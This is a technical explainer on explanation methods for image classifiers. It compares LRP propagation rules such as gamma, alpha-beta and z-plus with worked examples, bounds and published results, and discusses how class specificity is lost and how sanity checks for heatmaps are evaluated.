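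Q_k = Σ_j (u_j·|w⁻_jk| + v_j·w⁺_jk)

u_k = max(P_k, Q_k) and v_k = Q_k

The difference u_k − v_k equals max(P_k − Q_k, 0), the output of the original ReLU neuron. P_k includes the bias if it is positive, and Q_k includes its absolute value if it is negative.

For the neuron with activations 2, −1 and −2 and weights 3, −4 and 4, u can hold the positive activations and v the sizes of the negative ones, giving u = (2, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 2). Then P = 6 + 4 = 10 and Q = 8. The streams carry 10 and 8, and their difference is 2. If Q were 12, both streams would carry 12 and the neuron's output would be zero, but the streams would still reflect the strength of its inputs.

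Every contribution in this network is non-negative, so the gamma rule's boost to positive contributions has no effect, as in an average-pooling layer after ReLUs. Zimmermann and Loho's method, SplitLRP, therefore uses γ = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁶. For the neuron above, the relevance of u_k splits 0.6 to the first input and 0.4 to the second, and all the relevance of v_k goes to the third.

The opposing input remains, whereas α1β0 would discard it. A negative weight moves relevance from one stream to the other, so the stream that relevance ends up in depends on whether its path back from the output has crossed an even or odd number of negative weights.

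The split also introduces arbitrary choices. Adding 1 to every u_j and v_j leaves their differences, and so the network's output, unchanged. For the neuron above, however, P becomes 21 and Q becomes 19. The relevance of u_k then splits 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, so the opposing input receives some of it. Such adjustments are hard to avoid, because without subtraction the activations grow rapidly with depth. Zimmermann and Loho multiply a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever one exceeds 10, then correct the streams so that their difference matches the original activation. The total relevance equals the output of the u stream instead of the logit, and that output also depends on these adjustments.

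They compared SplitLRP with the gamma rule at γ = 0.25 on 566 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using two measures. The pointing game score is the fraction of images in which the most relevant pixel lies inside the object. Pixel flipping measures how far the logit drops as the most relevant pixels are replaced, up to 20% of the image. Higher scores are better on both.

| Network | Method | Layer | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
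|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SplitLRP | 26 | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| VGG-16 | γ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.680 | 1.918 |
| VGG-16 | γ = 0.25 | 14 | 0.611 | 2.255 |
| VGG-16 | Random heatmap | – | 0.458 | 1.585 |
| ResNet-18 | SplitLRP | First | 0.587 | 0.697 |
| ResNet-18 | γ = 0.25 | First | 0.852 | 1.737 |
| ResNet-18 | Random heatmap | – | 0.440 | 1.067 |

On VGG-16, SplitLRP was better than the gamma rule at pointing to the object, but Zimmermann and Loho took its heatmap from a late layer and the gamma heatmaps from earlier ones, so the heatmaps differ in layer as well as rule. On ResNet-18, where both heatmaps come from the first layer, SplitLRP did worse on both measures. Its pixel-flipping score was below that of a random heatmap on both networks, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it is competitive on VGG-16.

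Zimmermann and Loho get their best results from SplitCAM, which multiplies activations by adjusted gradients in the split network and does not use LRP. The split can handle some activation functions with negative outputs, such as ELU and Swish, by first replacing them with small ReLU networks. They also outline a split for transformers but leave adapting SplitLRP to transformers for future work.

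## Why the rules smooth the heatmap

The gamma and alpha-beta rules limit how much surplus relevance the cancellation inside neurons can produce, whereas splitting the network into two streams removes the cancellation. A heatmap from the basic rule looks speckled because neighbouring pixels receive large amounts of relevance with opposite signs. If every neuron sends down less positive and less negative relevance, the heatmap is less speckled.

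### From one neuron to a stack of layers

The shares of a whole layer form a redistribution matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Under the basic rule, the example neuron's column is (3, 2, −4). A column sums to 1 when the rule conserves relevance. The sum of a column's absolute values is the total relevance, ignoring sign, that the neuron sends down for each unit it receives.

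Under the gamma rule, as its conversion to an alpha-beta rule showed, the absolute shares of a neuron without a bias sum to

1 + 2c/(1 − c + γ)

This sum rises with the cancellation ratio c and falls as γ grows. The neuron with the largest c in a layer has the largest sum, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* uses that sum as the norm of the layer's matrix. Propagating relevance through the layer can multiply its total absolute size by at most this factor.

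The factors multiply from layer to layer. If one layer can at most triple the total and the next can at most double it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. For a whole network,

total absolute relevance of the pixels ≤ |logit| · Π_l (1 + 2c_l/(1 − c_l + γ_l))

where c_l is the largest cancellation ratio in layer l and γ_l is the setting used there.

Under the alpha-beta rule, the factor is α + β in every layer. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the worst neuron in each of ten layers has c = 0.8, like the example neuron.

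| Rule | Largest factor for one layer | Largest factor for ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| γ = 0.25 | 4.56 | 3.8 million |
| α2β1 | 3 | 59,049 |
| γ = 1 | 2.33 | 4,784 |
| z-plus rule (α1β0) | 1 | 1 |

A modest difference at one neuron compounds with depth. Going from the basic rule to γ = 0.25 roughly halves the factor for a single layer, but divides it by about 900 for ten layers.

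Real layers probably contain neurons with a higher c than this one. Among thousands of neurons, some will have just enough positive input to fire, which puts c close to 1. The factor for γ = 0.25 is then close to 9, and the factor for ten layers is again close to 3.5 billion. Under the basic rule, the factor grows without limit as c approaches 1.

### Why the bound is far above the actual relevance

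These numbers are upper bounds, and a heatmap normally stays far below them. They are calculated as if all the relevance in a layer passed through the neuron with the most cancellation, but that neuron usually has a small output and so has little relevance to distribute. They also leave out cancellation between positive and negative messages that reach the same input.

The four neighbouring inputs at the edge of a bright object, with activations 8, 6, 3 and 1, show both effects. The three neurons above them have cancellation ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.33. When the middle neuron has g = 0.5, the three neurons have relevances of 2, 1.5 and 2, which sum to 5.5.

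| Rule | Bound | Total size of all messages | Total absolute relevance of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 38.5 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| γ = 0.25 | 22 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| α2β1 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| γ = 1 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| z-plus rule | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the basic rule, the bound is nearly three times the relevance that the inputs receive, even for a single layer. Ranking the rules by their bounds can also give a different order than ranking them by the relevance in their heatmaps. The bound is lower for α2β1 than for γ = 0.25, but the α2β1 heatmap contains more positive and more negative relevance, because two of the three neurons here have a c of 0.5 or less. At such neurons, α2β1 inflates the shares at least as much as the basic rule does.

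When the last column equals the net relevance, no input has negative relevance, so the heatmap cannot alternate between red and blue. Positive relevance can still be uneven. For example, with g = 1.5 at the middle neuron, the z-plus rule gives the four inputs relevances of 2, 4.5, 2 and 0.

### Stability and sensitivity

If we judged rules only by a bound that keeps falling as γ grows, we would always choose the z-plus rule. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* also examines all the singular values of the redistribution matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

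The researchers use the largest singular value to measure stability. If it is small, a small change in the relevance at the output can cause only a small change in the heatmap. They use the norm of all the singular values to measure sensitivity, which is how much the heatmap responds to the choice of output. A matrix with one large singular value and many near zero turns almost every output into the same pattern, so the heatmap loses its class specificity.

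Comparing two neurons shows how the measures change. Neuron A is the example neuron, with contributions +6, +4 and −8. Neuron B receives the same three inputs, with contributions −6, +4 and +4. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

| Rule | Column for A | Column for B | Largest singular value | Norm | Norm ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3, 2, −4 | −3, 2, 2 | 6.11 | 6.78 | 1.11 |
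| γ = 0.25 | 1.67, 1.11, −1.78 | −1.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 3.12 | 3.54 | 1.14 |
| α2β1 | 1.2, 0.8, −1 | −1, 1, 1 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 1.17 |
| γ = 1 | 1, 0.67, −0.67 | −0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| γ = 3 | 0.75, 0.5, −0.25 | −0.23, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| z-plus rule | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.20 |

Both measures fall as γ grows, so heatmaps become more stable but less sensitive. Neither measure alone is enough to choose γ. The basic rule has the largest norm, but much of that norm comes from inflated shares, and a noisy heatmap that changes wildly between outputs would also count as sensitive.

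The ratio in the last column removes the overall scale. With two outputs it lies between 1, when both columns show the same pattern, and 1.41, when the columns are equally long and have no overlap. It peaks at an intermediate γ, near 3. At low γ the two columns partly mirror each other, and in the z-plus limit they overlap at the second input with nothing negative to offset it. The peak is specific to these two neurons and does not carry over to a real network.

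The researchers combine stability and sensitivity into one score, so an explanation cannot do well by being stable alone.

Binder and colleagues also show that, for a single layer with R outputs, the largest singular value under the alpha-beta rule is at most √R·√(α² + β²). This bound is √R for α1β0 and 2.24·√R for α2β1. For the two-neuron layer above, the bounds are 1.41 and 3.16, and the largest singular values are well below them.

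They also state that any conserving rule for a layer with S inputs has √(R/S) as one of its singular values. Their proof shows the slightly weaker result that the largest singular value is at least √(R/S). In the two-neuron example, this lower bound is 0.82 and the z-plus rule's singular values are 0.84 and 0.56, so the rule is almost as stable as conservation allows.

These bounds are of little use for a whole network, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. The factors √R multiply across layers, and a layer of 4,096 neurons, like the last hidden layer of VGG-16, contributes a factor of 64.

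### Pixel-flipping and entropy

Singular values describe the rule's arithmetic but don't show whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. Pixel-flipping tests this by replacing the most relevant pixels first and recording how quickly the score drops. The usual summary is the area under the score curve, and a smaller area is better.

This test depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so doubling every relevance value does not change the result. Speckle affects the result because a background pixel with a large, spurious positive relevance is replaced before a pixel on the object.

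A weakness of the test is that the score may drop simply because a photograph with hundreds of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this distribution shift as a major concern with tests that manipulate the input of a trained network.

Entropy measures how widely a heatmap spreads its relevance, without running the network at all. Dividing the absolute relevance of each pixel by the total gives fractions q_i that sum to 1, and the entropy is

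H = −Σ_i q_i·log₂ q_i

A heatmap's entropy is 2 bits if four pixels share all the relevance equally, and 15.6 bits if all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image do. Low entropy means a concentrated heatmap, which people usually find easier to read.

Entropy ignores where the pixels are. Four equally relevant pixels give 2 bits whether they form a block or sit in the corners of the image, although only the block looks like part of an object. In *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this objection to entropy, sparsity and counts of salient pixels. They propose an additional measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins a set of points.

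A wrong explanation can also score well on entropy. A heatmap with all its relevance on one arbitrary pixel has an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

### Which γ the measures favour

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* tests eleven values of γ on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, and eighty on a small network with MNIST handwritten digits. It uses 100 images for each network.

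| Measure | Best γ, VGG-16 on ImageNet | Best γ, small MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined spectral score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The γ values for ImageNet differ by a factor of more than seven. With γ = 0.04, an opposing contribution has 96% of the weight of a supporting one, and the absolute values of the example neuron's shares sum to 7.67, not far below the 9 under the basic rule. With γ = 0.3, the relative weight is 77% and the sum is 4.2.

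The researchers warn that the measures disagree. This is probably because pixel-flipping and entropy each score a single heatmap for a single output, while the combined score also counts how much the heatmaps for different outputs differ. Noise worsens the pixel-flipping and entropy scores, and a larger γ makes the heatmaps for different outputs more alike.

Pixel-flipping and entropy support the value of 0.25 that Montavon chose for VGG-16 in his tutorial, but only roughly, because the eleven values are widely spaced and 100 images is a small sample. All six values are still far from the 100 and 1,000 that Binder and colleagues used.

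The best values for the digit network are lower under pixel-flipping and entropy. A weaker correction may be enough in a small network because inflation has fewer layers to build up in, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

In a larger pixel-flipping test, reported in the supplement to their paper, Binder and colleagues replaced parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most relevant, and plotted the network's output for a range of settings. On ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny, the results were again worse when γ was too low, and also when β was too high. Noise explains both, because a low γ approaches the basic rule and a high β increases the positive and negative shares together.

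The spectral experiments also covered Shapley values, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Multiplying a heatmap by ten multiplies every singular value by ten but leaves its pixel-flipping score and entropy unchanged. Conservation fixes the scale across gamma settings, but a gradient can have any size, so comparing raw singular values between LRP and a gradient method would mix differences in heatmap size with differences in quality.

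### Averaging heatmaps over many copies

SmoothGrad averages out speckle over noisy copies of the input, which takes one backward pass per copy. Gamma and alpha-beta rules reduce speckle within a single pass, but a user can also average their heatmaps. In medical imaging, for example, practitioners average the heatmaps from several recoloured versions of the same tissue image. Binder and colleagues asked how many copies such an average needs.

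The error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m copies, under every method. The methods differ in the constant, which depends on the range of values a pixel's relevance can take. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

m = (range² / 2t²) · ln(2/δ)

as a number of copies that keeps the error below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

To find the range, they set the relevance at the output to 1 and bounded the positive and the negative totals after each layer. For α1β0, which has no negative shares, every pixel's relevance lies between 0 and 1 at any depth. For β above zero and n layers, their range is

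2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

This formula contains no weights. The corresponding range for the gradient is proportional to the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, and that product can be very large. Binder and colleagues compare the alpha-beta rule to gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients during training.

The gamma rule's range is free of weights only under the condition from earlier, γ > 1 and c < √γ, which depends on the network and the image. Given that condition, their range for n layers is

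2ⁿ⁻¹ · bⁿ⁻¹ · ((1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) + 1/(√γ − 1))

where b is the larger of the two fractions in the last bracket.

Both formulas overstate the range because of the factor 2ⁿ⁻¹. A step in the proof adds two terms and replaces the smaller one with the larger, which doubles the bound at every layer. As γ grows, the gamma formula tends to 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 32,768 for 16 layers, although the gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule, which has a range of 1. Multiplying the layers' largest absolute column sums, as in the spectral analysis, avoids the doubling. For the gamma rule, the condition c < √γ limits each sum to (1 + γ + √γ)/(1 + γ − √γ).

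| Rule | Range for 16 layers, Binder and colleagues | Range from multiplying column sums |
|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | 1 | 1 |
| α2β1 | 3.2 billion | 43 million |
| γ = 100 | 191,000 | 24 |
| γ = 1,000 | 56,000 | 2.7 |

The tighter bounds bring large γ close to α1β0, but they change little for α2β1, whose bound still grows as 3ⁿ.

Even the smallest range isn't useful for choosing the number of copies. With a range of 1, 185 copies are needed to keep the error at or below 0.1 with 95% probability. But when the total relevance is 1, a typical pixel in a 224-by-224 image has a relevance of about 0.00002, so an error of 0.1 is about 5,000 times as large. Practitioners use tens of copies, and measurements are more informative at that scale.

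Binder and colleagues made such measurements in their comparison of two averaged heatmaps, introduced with the gamma rule. Each average uses 25 noisy copies. The table gives the gradient's median distance between the two averages divided by each rule's, so a value above 1 means that the rule's averages agree more closely than the gradient's. For the rows marked "scaled", the researchers divided each average by its length before measuring the distance.

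| Network | Heatmaps | α1β0 | α2β1 | γ = 1,000 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Raw | 447 | 69 | 438 | 423 |
| ResNet-50 | Scaled | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | Raw | 2,378 | 726 | 2,218 | 1,490 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | Scaled | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | Raw | 14,156 | 1,945 | 1,235 | 851 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | Scaled | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ratios in the hundreds and thousands mostly reflect how small LRP's values are. LRP divides a fixed total among all the pixels, so two heatmaps are numerically close whether or not their patterns agree. Scaling removes this effect and leaves α1β0 with an advantage of two to three times. The theory covers only the raw heatmaps, so this smaller advantage is an experimental finding without a proof.

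On the two convolutional networks, the scaled results followed the order expected from the column sums. α1β0 and the large γ settings did about equally well, while α2β1 did worse and had no advantage over the gradient on ResNet-50 at 25 copies. α1β0 beat both the gradient and gradient times input in every scaled comparison, including those where the copies differed in brightness, contrast and colour instead of noise. Its smallest ratio across both baselines was 2.1.

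On the transformer, the gamma rule did worse than the gradient after scaling, and more recoloured copies did not help. At γ = 1,000, its ratio against gradient times input fell from 0.4 with 25 copies to 0.2 with 100. Negative activations are probably the cause here too.

The gamma rule also gave poor results for some images on ResNet-50. With 100 noisy copies and γ = 100, the gradient's median distance was still 2.1 times the rule's, but a paired test over the 1,000 images found no advantage for the rule. Binder and colleagues attribute such cases to outliers, images for which the two averages are very far apart, and conclude that γ = 100 is often too small. A denominator close to zero in a few neurons would produce such outliers.

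## How class specificity is lost

The gamma and alpha-beta rules make heatmaps more stable, but a heatmap can also be stable because it does not depend on the class it is supposed to explain. In the spectral measurements on VGG-16, this appeared as a loss of sensitivity at large γ. Sixt and colleagues proved that under the z-plus rule, the heatmap's dependence on the class vanishes as the number of layers grows.

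### The rank-one theorem

Under the z-plus rule, no entry of a layer's redistribution matrix is negative. If Z_1 is the matrix of the layer nearest the pixels and Z_n that of the top layer, the heatmap for class k is

R = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · r_k

where r_k holds the logit of class k in position k and zeros elsewhere. The class enters only through r_k, at the far right.

The theorem states that if a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c. The z-plus rule conserves relevance, so every column of the product sums to 1, and in the limit the columns are identical. The heatmap for any class is then c multiplied by that class's logit. Software rescales heatmaps before colouring them, so every class produces the same picture,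 with the colours reversed if the logit is negative.

The proof is based on the angles between columns. Each column of Z_1·Z_2 is a non-negative combination of the columns of Z_1, so it lies in the cone they span. Each further matrix mixes the columns again, and the cone narrows toward a single direction.

Two classes and two pixels are enough to see this. Suppose that in every layer the first neuron sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first input and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron sends 0.4 and 0.6. The matrix is

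Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Start with a relevance of 1 for "cat", the first neuron, or for "dog", the second.

| Layers | Heatmap for "cat" | Heatmap for "dog" | Difference at the first pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |
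| Limit | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two classes' relevance by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. After the first layer, "dog" has more relevance at the second pixel than at the first, but after the second layer both classes have more at the first.

For larger matrices, a standard result about matrices whose columns sum to 1 gives a similar bound. If every two neurons in a layer have at least 20% of their shares in common, the layer shrinks the absolute difference between two heatmaps with equal totals to at most 80% of its previous size. After sixteen such layers, less than 3% of the original difference would remain.

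This bound also explains why the theorem excludes limits with a zero column or two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if the two neurons share no inputs, so their relevance never mixes. Convolutional layers come close to this case because neurons at distant positions receive input from different patches. With filters one pixel wide, convergence occurs only within each position. Wider filters overlap, so relevance also mixes across positions, but more slowly than in a fully connected layer.

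The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has 16 layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers, treating the filters as one pixel wide. The columns of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast and were identical to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

Excitation backpropagation and the pixel rules from deep Taylor decomposition also produce non-negative matrices, so the theorem covers them. Including the opposing inputs does not by itself avoid the problem. A more recent rule, from *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026), gives a neuron's supporting inputs the fraction x̄ of its relevance and its opposing inputs the fraction 1 − x̄, where x̄ is the neuron's activation divided by the largest in its layer. In a ReLU network both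 fractions lie between 0 and 1, so every share is non-negative and the argument for convergence applies here too.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a small classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 validation images. In one test, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used α1β0 on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After they scaled both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences was 0.000371.

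A second test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. Adebayo and co-workers proposed this check in 2018, arguing that an explanation should change when the network does. For the converging methods, the SSIM between the original and new heatmaps stayed close to 1 even after randomization had reached the convolutional layers. With α1β0, randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of the heatmap, as the rank-one limit predicts.

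The third test measured convergence directly. The researchers replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They used five random vectors per image and compared convolutional layers position by position. Every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99 in at least one network. The median for α1β0 was above 0.999999 on the small six-layer network, so class specificity can be lost even when a network is not very deep.

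DeepLIFT, which explains the change in a network's output relative to a reference input, also treats positive and negative contributions separately. It avoids convergence because negative weights mix positive and negative relevance by turning each into the other. In an experiment that removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

### Rules with negative shares

The theorem does not cover α2β1 or the gamma rule at finite γ, because their matrices contain negative entries, which can make class differences grow. If the two columns of the small example were (1.5, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), each layer would multiply the difference between "cat" and "dog" by 1.3.

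Nevertheless, α2β1 converged in the experiments. So did α5β4, considerably on ResNet-50 but less strongly on VGG-16, where its heatmaps were also noisier. A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, suggests why. Suppose that, for each neuron in a layer with n inputs, a random half of the inputs support it and the other half oppose it, with equal shares within each half. Every entry of the matrix is then 1/n plus or minus s/n, where s = α + β is the sum of a neuron's absolute shares. The 1/n term is the same for all neurons and carries the total relevance. The s/n terms have random signs, so most of the difference between two classes' relevance cancels as it passes through the layer, and the length of that difference changes by a factor of about s/√n.

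| Rule | s | Factor for 256 inputs | Factor for 4,096 inputs | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Converged |
| α2β1 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | Converged |
| α5β4 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.14 | Converged less strongly on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule | About √n | About 1 | About 1 | Did not converge |

The basic rule has no fixed s. If the contributions are random, the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to n while their net sum grows only with √n, so s is about √n and the differences survive. In this model, the inflated shares that make the basic rule noisy therefore also preserve the class information.

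By the conversion between the two rules, γ = 1 gives the same shares as α2β1 at a neuron whose inputs almost cancel, and γ = 0.25 gives the same shares as α5β4. At neurons with less cancellation, s is smaller. If real layers behave roughly like the random ones, using γ = 1 throughout a network should lose about as much class information as α2β1, and γ = 0.25 should lose at least as much as α5β4.

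This is a prediction, because Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule and trained weights are not random. It agrees with the combined spectral score on VGG-16, which was best at a γ of only 0.04. At that setting, a heavily cancelling neuron has shares equivalent to α = 26 and β = 25. A moderate γ therefore lessens the problem, and the theorem's guarantee of total loss of class specificity applies only in the limit of large γ.

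### Salient objects and contrastive heatmaps

Two years before the theorem, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had reported its effect on heatmaps in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied the z-plus rule in all layers except the first of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image they made one heatmap for each of the three highest-scoring classes and one for a random set of ten classes from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical and marked the foreground objects. For photographs showing both a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

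The heatmaps also looked alike when the propagation started lower in the network, from eight different neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. Most of the convergence must therefore take place below that layer, in the convolutional part.

Sixt and colleagues attribute the similarity of the heatmaps to the matrices, and reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that it comes from the pattern of active neurons. An inactive neuron receives no relevance, and max-pooling passes relevance only to the largest input, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class. But this is also true of the basic rule, whose heatmaps do change with the class. The heatmaps in the small matrix example still converge, even though it has no inactive neurons or pooling.

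The remedy that Gu and colleagues proposed is to subtract a second heatmap, for everything the class is not:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

There are two ways to construct the second heatmap. One divides the logit of the explained class evenly among all the other classes and propagates it down from there. The other reverses the signs of the weights that lead to the explained class. The first and second heatmaps start with the same total, so their common part cancels without further scaling when one is subtracted from the other. The contrastive heatmaps for "zebra" marked only the zebras, even when a herd of zebras and a herd of another animal were both present.

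To test the result on the ImageNet validation images, the researchers covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the most relevant pixel and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for the plain heatmaps and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16, the gain was small, with drops of 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back, had the largest drop on VGG-16, 0.448, although its heatmaps also hardly depend on the class. Most of these images show a single kind of object, so a method that always marks the main object can do well on this test.

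Subtracting the heatmaps of different classes recovers what little class information survives the propagation. In the small matrix example, subtracting the two heatmaps after four layers still shows that "cat" gives more relevance to the first pixel, but the difference is 0.008, compared with 0.3 after one layer. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction does not resolve the underlying convergence. Gu and colleagues themselves found that heatmaps for similar classes remained similar. Subtraction is still used, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) lists it as a workaround for LRP rules that do not respond to the class.

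### Using the rules only in lower layers

Another way to try to preserve class specificity is to keep the signed evidence in the upper layers and use the positive-favouring rules only below them. Sixt and colleagues tested a common combination, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 or α2β1 in all the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the heatmaps now changed when the weights did. The random relevance vectors did not converge in the fully connected layers, but they began to converge as soon as they reached the convolutional layers.

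A small example shows what this combination preserves. Suppose the upper layers assign a relevance of 3 to the zebra region and −1 to the elephant region when explaining "zebra", and swap these values when explaining "elephant". Suppose also that the lower layers have converged within each region and always split its relevance 0.6 to 0.4 between two pixels.

| Explained class | Two pixels on the zebra | Two pixels on the elephant |
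|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.8, 1.2 | −0.6, −0.4 |
| Elephant | −0.6, −0.4 | 1.8, 1.2 |

These heatmaps are class-specific, since each marks the right animal in red. Within an animal, however, the patterns for the two classes differ only in scale. If the classes were two breeds of cat, the heatmaps could not show that the ears supported one breed and the fur the other. Sixt and colleagues describe this as local scaling that cannot highlight different details. The convergence objection therefore still holds within each region, but no longer for the image as a whole.

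The size of a region depends on where the rules change. Montavon's setting for VGG-16, which uses γ = 0.25 only in the first three blocks, keeps the regions small and should preserve more detail than α1β0 in all five blocks.

The combination works less well on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. An average-pooling layer before it reduces a 7-by-7 grid of positions to one value per channel, so the gradient is the same at all 49 positions and the basic rule in the last layer gives little control over where relevance goes. On such a small grid, a few filters three positions wide are enough to mix relevance from almost everywhere, and the experiments showed convergence across the whole image. Users would also have to keep signed rules in some of the upper convolutional layers.

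### Problems with layer-randomization tests

Part of the case against these rules comes from a test that replaces the weights of the upper layers with random ones. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using this test to rank methods. They found that LRP and guided backpropagation score badly on it but do better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the most relevant parts of the image and measures how far the prediction falls.

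The first cause they identify is noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two unrelated patches of noise the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, the best possible result on this test. Binder and colleagues prove that among heatmaps whose covariance is not negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score. Rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they pass the test easily whether or not they explain anything.

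The second cause is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations, where each activation in one group is at least K times as large as any in the other. For groups of equal size and K = 10, their formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the smaller activations contribute more than the larger ones to a neuron with random weights, when the larger ones' contribution is positive.

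They illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing all layers above layer 12. Their heatmaps used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a γ that fell from 1 to 0.01 through the convolutional layers. Across five random draws of the weights, the outline of a fish, a flagstick and the features of a face stayed highlighted, while skin and grass stayed blank. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing one late convolutional layer left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, so a heatmap that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

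These arguments are convincing against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change, and Binder and colleagues would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect. They do not invalidate the evidence against α1β0. Noise can explain a gradient's low similarity, but not α1β0's similarity near 1. The random-class comparison also leaves the network unchanged, so random weights cannot explain its result. The criticism does not affect the theorem.

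Heatmaps for different classes resemble each other partly because of preserved activations, since every class draws on the same features. But the relevance of a feature that supports "zebra" and counts against "elephant" should have opposite signs in the two heatmaps, which α1β0 does not allow.

### Heatmaps that resemble the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain the insensitivity differently in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the z-plus rule, guided backpropagation and similar methods reconstruct the input from the weights of the active neurons. They use cosine similarity to measure how closely the propagated result aligns with the image.

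The argument starts with a single layer of ReLU neurons whose random weights favour no direction. A neuron is active only if its weight vector points roughly the same way as the input. The ordinary gradient sums the active neurons' weight vectors with positive and negative coefficients, so the terms largely cancel. If a rule removes the negative terms, the remaining vectors all point roughly the same way as the input, and with enough neurons their sum points along the input itself. A second theorem extends the idea to deeper networks. It states that a relevance vector already aligned with a layer's activations gives better alignment in the layer below than an unaligned one, if the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

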